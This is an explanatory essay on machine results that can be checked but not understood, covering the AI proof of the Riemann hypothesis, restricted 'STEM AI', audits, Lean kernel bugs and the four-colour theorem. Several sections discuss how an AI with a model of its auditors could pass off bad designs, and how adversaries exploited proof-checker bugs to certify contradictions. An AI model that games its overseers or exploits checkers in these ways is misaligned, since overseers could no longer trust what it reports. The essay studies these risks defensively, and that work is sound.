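# Machine results that can be checked but not understood

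## Restricted AI, human models and the problem of unreadable answers

Computers sometimes produce results that people can confirm but cannot explain, such as a mathematical proof, a move in a board game, an algorithm or an engineering design. Some test shows that the proof holds or that the design works, but nobody can say why in terms that another person could use. In November 2026 this happened with the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for arguments that a computer can verify step by step, and no ordinary paper came with it. By the next day, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician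 just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had run several proof checkers over the code and found every step valid. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the proof almost unreadable for human beings.

Checking an output means confirming, by a set procedure, that it has the property claimed for it. Understanding it means knowing why it has that property, well enough to explain the reason, adapt it and use it elsewhere. An output is readable to someone who can gain this understanding from it with reasonable effort, so readability depends on the reader as well as the output.

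Anyone can check a solved Sudoku without understanding how the answer was reached. The puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three block must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Going through the 27 rows, columns and blocks confirms that a finished grid is correct, but does not show why a particular cell had to hold a 6. Understanding that requires a chain of deductions from the printed digits to the 6, and some chains are much easier to follow than others. Programs built for speed do not supply an easy one. According to *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021), they eliminate impossible values and search through trees of trial digits, whereas guidebooks for people teach logical deduction and pattern recognition and treat search trees as a last resort. The log of such a search would justify the answer completely, but hardly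 anyone would learn from it.

### An AI confined to technical subjects

This gap between checking and understanding bears on one proposal for making advanced AI safer, which is to build *restricted AI*. A restricted AI is confined to a technical domain such as mathematics or engineering and kept from learning about people. It is supposed to lack a *human model*, meaning information inside the system that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or notice. Much other AI safety research takes the opposite approach and tries to teach machines what people want, what they approve of and how they reason.

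Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its usual name, STEM AI, after the abbreviation for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a model that developers train only on abstract problems from these fields. During training, they use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a trained network computes, to make sure that the model reasons only about such problems.

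The main attraction is that a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be far less able to deceive people. Hubinger also suspects that leaving out human models makes other safety conditions easier to enforce, because a system that models agents is more likely to become agent-like itself. The loss of scope might be acceptable, because he thinks AI that solves purely technical problems, such as protein folding or developing nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains, including cures for major illnesses, than any other form of advanced AI.

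Hubinger does not present the scheme as safe by construction. The best possible solver of technical problems would probably acquire subsidiary goals that set it against people, whatever its subject matter. The sandbox may also fail, since a system that reasons only about technical matters could still, while solving a problem, create another model that reasons about everything else. Hubinger sees two possible repairs, both unproven. One is to prevent the system from running any optimization of its own, and the other is to ensure that any optimization it runs aims only at the immediate answer. A restricted AI also cannot do most of what people want from AI, including, in his view, the work of making later systems safe.

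One way to restrict an AI is to limit what it knows about people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes removing its agency instead. The paper's "Scientist AI" may only estimate probabilities, but it has to separate what is true from what people say, since people can lie or be mistaken.

### The argument from independent audits

Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) on why ignorance of people would be so valuable. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval or an impression formed in limited time. A human model captures these procedures but may miss what people want on reflection.

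In their example, engineers have built a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit system of a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about an invented city, and then on data about more outlandish ones to see whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Should the engineers now enter the real city's data and build the result?

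Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the reliability of an audit depends a good deal on whether the system holds a human model. In the audit, people look at a design and judge whether it is good. If the system has information about transit and none about people, a design that looks good most likely does so because it is good. If the system also has information about what people find convincing, a design can pass by being good or by suiting the auditors' taste. When a design suits their taste but isn't good, the auditors have only their own judgement to detect the problem, so the audit is no longer independent of what it is checking.

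The point can be put in terms of Bayes' rule. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good". Then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) · P(G) / [ P(L | G) · P(G) + P(L | not G) · P(not G) ].

A human model does harm by raising P(L | not G), the probability that a bad design looks good. In a hypothetical case, half of all designs are good, and nine in ten of the good ones look good. If one in ten bad designs also looks good, a design that passes inspection is good with probability 0.9. If the system's knowledge of its auditors raises that one in ten to nine in ten, the probability falls to 0.5, the same as before inspection. The audit then no longer helps distinguish good designs from bad ones, though it feels the same to the auditors.

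Kumar and Garrabrant say people should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to compose than a good one. That difference in difficulty surely varies by field. The judge in their story is also human, which matters because a program that checks a proof line by line has no tastes for an AI to learn.

They compare the situation to an examination. A student who studies the material and then sits the test gets a mark that reflects knowledge of the material fairly well. A student who studies past papers gets a mark that reflects skill at passing such tests, and the higher the mark, the less it need reveal about anything else. (This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people or machines aim at it.)

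Some of the problem remains even when the system knows nothing about people. When engineers find a flaw in a sandbox design, they reject the design, debug the system and run it again. Over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the engineers fail to see, even if no version contains any information about the engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop pressure. In-loop pressure arises when the system optimizes against a model of the judge while composing an answer. They consider in-loop pressure much stronger, partly because it acts far more often.

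The arithmetic above supports them, at least in a simple case. If engineers threw away each failed system and drew another at random, any design that passed would still be good with probability 0.9, no matter how many they had discarded. Debugging is worse than redrawing because it can remove the visible sign of a fault without fixing the fault. But debugging is only as fast as the people making the repairs, while a system with an internal model of the auditors can test thousands of drafts against that model before anyone sees one.

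The same essay concedes that a clean separation may not be possible. A transit system is for people to ride, so the statement of the task contains information about them. Even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. It is also hard to see how to turn a vague human wish into an exact technical specification without a human model or a great deal of human labour.

### Shah's objection

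Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disputed the case with Garrabrant in writing and then in a long conversation in February 2021. He accepted that a system which never learned much about people would be further from manipulating them, but he had doubts about what would be lost by restricting it in this way.

In Shah's view, the most useful thing people can do for a powerful system's safety may be to oversee how it thinks, by giving feedback on its reasoning as well as its results. But this feedback contains a lot of information about the people who give it, and a system trained on it will absorb some of that information. Developers who want a system to know nothing about people therefore have to give up most of this oversight. They can still reward correct results, but the system will then develop its own way of reasoning through something like evolution, with no guarantee that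 anybody would endorse that reasoning or could follow it. Shah thought that good oversight could prevent manipulation even by a system that knew a fair amount about its overseers, and that this approach was much more likely to succeed.

He also had narrower objections. An audit tests whether an output agrees with human preferences, so any output that passes carries some information about those preferences and cannot be fully independent of them. He preferred to treat independence as a matter of degree. A system that designs transistors will learn mostly about transistors even with a human supervisor, while one that writes advertisements will learn about people however its developers train it. A restricted AI somewhat better than people at physics might be safe because it knows nothing about them, but he worried that a vastly more capable one with goals of its own would have reason to learn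 about the outside world and could do so quickly.

By then, Garrabrant's strongest reason for the restricted route had changed from auditing the system's outputs to inspecting its internals. He guessed that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell a machine that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people. He saw no hope of telling a machine that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. A rule against modeling people at all is enforceable because it is crude. He argued that the dangers of the restricted route differ in kind from those of overseen systems and that few researchers were studying it, but he did not claim that it would probably succeed.

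The disagreement is mainly about how much to trust oversight, and neither man had evidence that could change the other's mind much. Later developments have supported Shah on feasibility. He had said that learning to reason from people would be far easier than discovering reasoning from scratch, and developers now work that way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the standard method, in which developers first train a model to imitate human language, reasoning and behaviour, and then use feedback to push it towards outputs that seem helpful. This is almost the opposite of a restricted AI. It also fits the condition that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, so the method's success does not answer their concern about safety.

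### The dilemma

Suppose someone builds a restricted AI and it returns a correct proof or a working design. People who try to extend the result, or to work out when it will stop applying, will want an explanation, because a passed check will not help them much with either.

Writing a readable explanation seems to require knowledge of its readers: which steps they can fill in themselves, which notation they know, and how much they can keep in mind at once. A system that knows only number theory or materials science lacks this knowledge, so it has no basis for choosing an argument people could follow over an equally valid one they couldn't, and its answer may be correct but unreadable. Developers could supply the knowledge, for instance by training the system on readers' reports of what they found clear. But the system would then have a human model, and the audit argument would apply to the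 explanation itself. An argument can feel clear without being sound, just as a transit plan can look good without being good, and the training would reward explanations for feeling clear.

Knowledge of people is plainly not enough to make answers readable. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still unreadable. However, Alpöge, quoted by Landymore, admitted that he had neither expected a readable proof nor tried to get one. It is harder to say whether such knowledge is necessary and, if so, how much.

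*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that justify a Sudoku solution one step at a time. Each step cites some filled cells and some rules that together force a digit. The obvious way to choose among the possible steps without asking anybody is to take the one that cites least, but this can pass over a step that people find easier. In the paper's opening example, one step towards a certain 6 cites four filled cells and three rules. The step people find easier cites eight filled cells and only one rule. Eight of nine places are full, so the last one takes the missing digit.

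The researchers then had 30 participants choose repeatedly between pairs of explanations, and used the choices to adjust how heavily the program counted each kind of cell and rule. On a fresh puzzle, the participants compared the program's new explanations with the smallest ones. After ten training choices, they still preferred the smallest explanations, picking them in 52.2% of cases and the new ones in 25.2%. After thirty, they picked the new explanations in 70.7% of cases and the smallest in 10.8%.

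A measure fitted to people therefore did better than one that took no account of them, even in a puzzle with a single type of rule. But the fitted part was only a small list of weights on features that the researchers had picked in advance, and a machine could hardly use it to deceive anyone. The participants reported only which explanation they preferred, and nobody tested whether they understood the preferred ones better. Kumar and Garrabrant warned against optimizing this kind of preference for what looks clear.

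## What makes an output checkable

To write 8051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, someone could divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would find a factor, 83, on the twenty-third attempt. Confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. For the product of two 300-digit primes, multiplying by the school method takes about 90,000 products of single digits, while dividing by each prime in turn would take more than 10^290 attempts. Better methods shorten the search enormously, but no published method makes it practical at this size on ordinary computers.

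An output is *checkable* if checking it takes much less work than finding it and does not require anyone to trust its source. For example, anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, and the product is the same whether the factors came from a careful mathematician or from a machine with hidden aims.

Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8051 but explains very little. The number 8051 is also 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Anyone who notices this knows why 8051 has those factors, and can factor 8091, which is 90² − 3², in the same way.

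Computer scientists use the class NP to define precisely which yes-or-no questions have answers that are easy to check. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short *certificate*, which is extra data that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer. Formally, some program V must exist such that the answer to a question x is yes exactly when V(x, w) accepts for some certificate w. The length of w and the running time of V may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is a question of this kind, and 83 is a certificate. NP limits only how long checking may take. The P versus NP problem is whether programs can also find the answers to all such questions that quickly, and most researchers expect that they cannot.

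The definition does not guarantee that a "no" answer can be checked. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe this asymmetry between "yes" and "no" for searches with no limit on the length of a certificate. One example settles a claim that something exists, but a claim that nothing of the kind exists needs a proof, because it covers infinitely many candidates and no list of failures can rule them all out. For any class of problems that no algorithm can decide, such as whether a mathematical statement has a proof, they show that a search with a computable stopping rule wrongly gives up on infinitely many solvable cases, however good its source of candidates. A reader may therefore be able to check an AI's proof, but not its report that it looked for a proof and found none.

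### Certificates

Some programs, called *certifying algorithms*, return a certificate with every answer, whether it is yes or no. For example, one such algorithm decides whether two colours are enough to colour a network of points joined by lines so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If they are, it returns such a colouring, which a short program can check line by line. If they are not, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, and because the number of lines is odd, two points of the same colour would end up side by side. The loop therefore shows why no colouring works, as well as confirming the answer. A network may contain many odd loops, though, and any of them would pass the check.

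The user still has to trust the checking program, but that program can be small enough to verify. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for certificates that accompany programs loaded into the Linux kernel. Its developers proved in Lean that the checker's logic is sound and that it uses at most linear time and memory. They used AI tools to develop the proofs, and Lean checked every one.

### Formal proofs and kernels

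A proof assistant such as Lean extends the same idea to mathematics in general. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, the function that swaps the halves of a pair proves "if A and B, then B and A". A small program called the *kernel* checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement, using the same method whatever the proof is about.

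People and AI systems write most Lean proofs with automation that fills in steps. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust this automation, because Lean's kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. The paper describes Lean's logic as slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which mathematicians commonly treat as the official foundation of their subject.

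Lean proofs normally rest on at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. When a construction treats related objects as the same, the third makes them equal in the result. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, including the extra axiom Lean records when a step is unfinished. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, ran the command on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and found only the usual three.

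Checking a result takes far less work than finding it. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, took hundreds of people years to write. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for proof checkers, Lean's official kernel checks all of it in 33.7 minutes of processor time, and the fastest checker does so in 63 seconds. Translating an argument into Lean can take much longer than running the kernel. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to produce OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that formalizing and checking it took another 17 hours.

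### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which allows the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, someone who exploits the bug can "prove" anything.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on certain parameters. Nanoda made that check but failed to verify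 a name elsewhere. The false proof contained an expression that the older nanoda version accepted, in a place the official kernel never inspected. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and nanoda's bug had been fixed the week before.

Other bugs appeared that summer. A few days before the Collatz file, Patrick Hulin had found a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that it did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs. In August, the developers closed three more routes to a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. One relied on overflowing a 32-bit counter on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Another also worked against nanoda, according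 to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof that exploited a function for splitting text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

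These bugs are a poor reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that Selsam's three exploits all need deliberately constructed input, which ordinary source code does not contain. The bugs matter more when a proof comes from an untrusted machine. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person first writes a file that contains the statements but no proofs. Comparator builds the machine's submission in an isolated environment, confirms that its statements and all the definitions they use match the person's file exactly, and rejects any axiom that the person has not allowed. It can then check the result with several kernels.

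A second kernel helps because a false proof has to get past both. If their faults were independent, and each missed one bad proof in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. But the Collatz file shows that an adversary can look for false proofs that both kernels accept, and kernels sometimes derive from the same code. Carneiro (2024) wrote the checker in *Lean4Lean* in Lean itself, partly so that he could prove things about its correctness. It had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its code was ported from the official code.

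None of these exploits required knowledge of people. A restricted AI trained to produce proofs that pass could in principle discover them from mathematics and software alone, so keeping it ignorant of its auditors would not protect the kernel. A faulty kernel is still easier to repair than a gullible auditor, because once someone finds the bug, a single fix protects every user and anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version. The Lean Kernel Arena now tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs, including ones built from past bugs, and 150 valid ones. The current official kernel classifies all of them correctly.

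### Certificates that no solution exists

Programs called solvers can often certify that a set of conditions has no solution. For example, if the statements a and b are each either true or false, they cannot meet all four of the conditions "a or b", "not a, or b", "a, or not b", and "not a, or not b". Whatever a is, the first two conditions force b to be true and the last two force it to be false.

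A solver records a long list of steps, each combining earlier conditions into a new one, until it reaches a contradiction. A small program can then check the list. With 300 statements, there are 2^300 possible assignments of true and false, or about 2 × 10^90, so checking even a billion steps takes far less work than trying every assignment. But these lists are not always short. A person can see by counting that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with no two sharing. Yet mathematicians have proved that any refutation of the opposite claim built only from steps of this kind grows exponentially with n. For large n, the list is too long even for a computer.

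Solvers and kernels can also be used together. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) extracted certificates from outside theorem provers and turned them into Lean proofs. Lean's kernel then checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust the outside software.

### Interactive proofs

An *interactive proof* replaces the written certificate with questions from a verifier and answers from a prover. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has little but can make random choices that the prover cannot predict.

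Suppose a prover claims that two networks of 30 points have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Checking every relabelling would mean going through about 2.7 × 10^32 cases. The verifier can instead toss a coin to secretly pick one of the networks, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which network it was. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one was picked, so the prover can only guess. A false claim would therefore survive twenty rounds with probability 2^−20, less than one in a million. More rounds can make this probability as small as the verifier wants, but never zero.

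*How to Avoid Debate* applies this approach to AI safety. In earlier work, two AI models argued in front of a weak judge, a setup that assumes the models are equally able and one of them is truthful. The paper shows that a single untrusted model can be enough, even for computations that consult an outside source such as human judgement. This holds when a small fraction of wrong answers from that source would not change the result, or when the answers follow a certain simple algebraic form. Human judgement does not obviously meet either condition, and people may all make the same mistake on the question that matters most.

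### Conviction without learning

Interactive proofs can convince a verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Computer scientists call these *zero-knowledge* proofs. In the standard example, the prover knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour, and wants to convince the verifier that such a colouring exists without revealing it.

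1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours around, for example by turning every red point blue, every blue point green and every green point red.
2. The prover writes each point's new colour on a card and seals it in an envelope. (Real systems use encryption instead of envelopes.)
3. The verifier picks one line of the network at random.
4. The prover opens the two envelopes at its ends, and the verifier confirms that the colours differ.

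If the network has m lines and no valid colouring, at least one line must join two equal colours, however the prover fills the envelopes. The verifier picks a bad line with probability at least 1/m, so a false claim survives k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)^k. For a network of 100 lines, this bound is about 37% after 100 rounds, 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 rounds, and 1 in 540 million after 2,000.

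The verifier ends up almost certain that a colouring exists but doesn't learn what it looks like. Because the prover reshuffles the colours in every round, the opened envelopes show only two different random colours. The verifier could have produced an identical record alone by picking two different colours at random each time.

The colouring example extends to every question in NP, because each can be translated into a question about colouring a network with three colours. One such question is whether a given statement has a formal proof of at most a given length. A prover could therefore convince mathematicians that a theorem has a proof without showing them any of it, so even strong conviction need not bring insight. With machine proofs, by contrast, people can usually download the whole argument but have no way to take it in.

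The verifier must choose lines at random, because a prover who could predict the choice could colour that line's two ends differently and ignore the rest of the network. People are bad at choosing at random, so a machine with a good model of a human verifier might predict their choices. Such a model would not help if the verifier used dice or a hardware random number generator.

### Tests

A statistical or laboratory test is the weakest of these checks, because it confirms only the cases that someone tried. If a design fails in a fraction p of uses, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A design that fails once in a thousand uses would pass 3,000 trials only about 5% of the time, so 3,000 passes are decent evidence against a failure rate that high, but weak evidence against a rate of one in a hundred thousand. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real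 use and that nobody selected the design for passing them. A system that has learned how a laboratory runs its tests could violate the second assumption, even if it has no model of the people who work there.

Kang and Kim explain how a proof can cover cases that tests never reach. The method is to find an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out failure. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a white square can never land on a black one, because each diagonal move preserves the colour, so nobody has to examine the possible games one by one. For a physical design, however, the proof applies to a mathematical model, and it still takes measurement to check whether the actual bridge or chip matches that model.

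### What people still have to read

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether the statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone defined a prime as a whole number with no divisors, forgetting that every number can be divided by itself. No number would qualify, so the kernel would correctly accept a proof that every prime is larger than a million.

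Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much people still have to read when software checks the proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs that had no gaps and used only the standard axioms. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, and the statements, in separate files, came to 55.6 kilobytes. To find out what OpenAI had proved, people therefore needed to read about a quarter of one per cent of the code.

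That small part was demanding to check. The statement files contained 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions. Every file imported Mathlib, but the files defined the central concepts themselves instead of using Mathlib's definitions, which many mathematicians had already examined. One file, on a problem that matters for cryptography, had 40 definitions, including its own versions of a computer and of NP. Two others had only three each. The reader has to compare every such definition with its usual meaning, and for some of the results this takes a specialist who also reads Lean fluently. OpenAI's records gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI had done the review. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a person may still have read the statements, and that file size is only a crude measure of reading effort.

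They also argue that no program can take over this last step completely. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if the question is formalized first, and then a person has to judge whether that formal version is faithful. The argument seems right, but machines can still shorten the work. If a kernel checks a proof that a new definition is equivalent to the one in Mathlib, the reader can skip the new one. Using library definitions from the start, as Kallel and El Louadi recommend, is better still. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because, as Schiller found, the theorem proved by those 175,187 files uses Mathlib's own definition, which is only a few lines long.

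For restricted AI, it matters who writes the statement. If a person writes it before the machine starts work, as comparator requires, the machine needs no knowledge of people and cannot shape what they read. If the machine also writes the statement, with a few dozen definitions of its own, people have to judge whether it looks right, which is the kind of audit Kumar and Garrabrant worried about.

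## Proofs too long to survey: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof relied on computer calculations that nobody could realistically repeat by hand. Until then, mathematicians had generally expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that one person could read and follow all of it.

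The new proof troubled people for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Nobody could read every step, so nobody could personally vouch for the whole proof. And even people who were sure it was correct did not feel they knew why four colours are enough. A proof can have one of these faults without the other, since a short calculation may be easy to survey but explain nothing, and a proof with millions of steps may follow a plan that fits on a page.

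### How the four-colour proof works

The proof of the four-colour theorem turns a map into a network, with a point for each region and a line joining each pair of neighbours. Adding lines never makes a network easier to colour, so it is enough to consider networks in which every face is a triangle. If four colours were too few for some of these, there would be a smallest counterexample, one with as few points as possible. Appel and Haken showed that no such network can exist.

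The argument starts from Euler's formula. If a network has V points, E lines and F faces, counting the outside as a face, then V − E + F = 2. Every face has three sides and every line borders two faces, so 3F = 2E, which gives E = 3V − 6. If d is the number of neighbours of a point, adding up d over all the points counts every line twice and gives 2E = 6V − 12. The values of 6 − d therefore add up to 12. Since this total is positive, some point must have five neighbours or fewer.

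A point with three neighbours cannot occur in the smallest counterexample. If we remove it, four colours are enough for the rest, which is smaller than any counterexample. We can then put the point back and give it a colour that its neighbours do not use.

With four neighbours, this fails if they all have different colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around the point. If no path of red and blue points joins the red neighbour to the blue one, we can exchange red and blue on the red neighbour and on every point joined to it by a red and blue path. This turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the missing point. If a red and blue path does join the two neighbours, it forms a closed loop with the missing point, with the green neighbour on one side and the yellow one on the other. No path of green and yellow points can cross this loop, so exchanging green and yellow on the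 green neighbour's side frees green.

Alfred Kempe published this argument in 1879, along with a similar one for five neighbours. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found that the five-neighbour argument was wrong.

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan but replaced the point with five neighbours by a long list of larger arrangements, called *configurations*. Each configuration had to be *reducible*, meaning that a smallest counterexample cannot contain it. The list had to be *unavoidable*, meaning that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one configuration from it. Together, these properties imply that no counterexample exists.

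Appel and Haken used *discharging* to show that the list was unavoidable. Each point starts with a charge of 6 − d, so the charges total 12. Fixed rules then move charge between nearby points without changing the total, so at least one point ends up with a positive charge. Appel and Haken chose the rules so that a configuration from the list lies near every point that ends up with a positive charge. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* notes that people could verify this part by hand, although a computer search had found the list. Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, helped with the hand checking, according to *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020).

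The computer checked that the configurations were reducible. In the simplest case, the program took each colouring of the ring of points around a configuration and tried to colour the inside, if necessary after exchanging colours outside the ring as Kempe had done. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) reports that Appel and Haken used rings of up to 14 points. A ring of that size has 199,291 colourings, even when colourings that differ only in the names of the colours count as one. The first list had nearly 2,000 configurations, which Appel and Haken later cut to about 1,480 (published counts range from 1,476 to 1,482).

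Haken told a congress in Helsinki in 1978 that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Gamburd (2026) recounts the remark in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. Someone reading a hundred pages a day would finish in ten months, but would be very unlikely to notice a single wrong entry.

### Later proofs of the same theorem

In 1997, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the same kind, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, but it still depended on a computer. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues explain in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014) that they gave no written proof for two of the proof's lemmas and stated only that they had verified them by machine. After finding this proof, Thomas still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on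 the Four-Color Theorem*.

Sceptics still had to trust the printed argument, the special-purpose programs and the match between the two. In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of this burden by putting the definition of a map, the reasoning and the case checks into the proof assistant Coq, whose kernel then checked them all. His proof largely ended doubts about the theorem's truth, because nobody needed to read the cases any longer. But it used the same 633 configurations, so it gave no new reason why four colours are enough.

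A partial explanation came only in 2026. Earlier proofs guarantee only one place in a network where a reduction is possible, near a point that still has positive charge after discharging. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the network. They occur almost everywhere, even in large "flat" regions where every charge is zero after discharging. Carsten Thomassen, one of the team, compares them to handles for getting hold of a map. He says of their number, "Nobody knew that before" (Nield, 2026, *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution*).

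This discovery makes colouring maps faster. The 1997 method removes a fixed number of points at a time and may have to go through the whole network after each removal, so a map with ten times as many regions can take about a hundred times as long to colour. With many handles, a program can shrink the network by a constant fraction in each round. The running time then grows only slightly faster than the number of regions, and with the method in a second paper it grows in proportion to that number. Flat regions also exist on other surfaces, such as a ring doughnut, so the idea may work for maps drawn on those.

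Mathematicians learned more about the theorem from this proof than from Appel and Haken's, but it relies far more on computers and is harder to survey. It uses over 8,200 configurations, which no person needs to look at, and programs that sort more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods into manageable groups. The checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. The proof has no formal version, because a proof assistant would first need an accepted formal account of the programming language C++.

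### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof had changed what mathematics is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof is something that mathematicians can survey.
2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because a computer carried out an essential part of it.
3. Either the theorem has no proof, then, or mathematicians now use the word "proof" for something new.
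4. Mathematicians accept the theorem as proved, so their concept of proof has changed.
5. Their confidence rests partly on evidence that computers are reliable. They therefore know the theorem partly from experience, and mathematics has become partly empirical.

Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. At first, Simon publishes proofs that the others can follow. Later he only tells them that he has verified a result, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer has the same logical form. The difference is that people have good evidence for trusting computers, but it comes from engineering and experience.

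Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is not part of what makes something a proof. People want to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct. If a machine gives them another way to find out, they have a new method of checking but the same concept of proof. Kempe's mistake supports Teller's view. Kempe's argument was short enough for anyone to survey, yet mathematicians took eleven years to see that it did not prove the theorem.

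The claim that nobody can survey the proof is harder to dispute. Gamburd points out that people devised the strategy and the reduction to cases, and that the machine's part was generally seen as tedious rather than deep. But if even one configuration were irreducible, the proof would have a gap, however well people understood the plan.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, denied that anything new had happened. They argued that anyone who does a long multiplication in a traditional proof relies on having used a sound method, carried it out correctly and copied down the right answer. If trusting a computer makes a proof empirical, trusting one's own arithmetic does too, and much of mathematics was empirical long before 1976. Their reply challenges only the novelty of Tymoczko's conclusion about experience, not its truth.

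In 1998, Tyler Burge challenged the inference that relying on a computer makes mathematical knowledge depend on experience. Someone who learns a theorem from a colleague has to hear it, but in his view hearing only passes the theorem on and is not part of the justification for believing it. He argued that knowledge gained through a computer can likewise be independent of experience. However, trust in such a source is only a default, and it lapses when there is a reason for doubt. Burge's argument therefore gives little support to anyone who takes an untrusted AI's word for a result, as the Martians took Simon's.

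Secco and Pereira (2017) return to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and conclude that some of the supposed problems are not real problems. But the whole debate was about how people can know that the theorem is true. A perfectly reliable computer would settle that question without showing why four colours are enough.

### Proof as a social process

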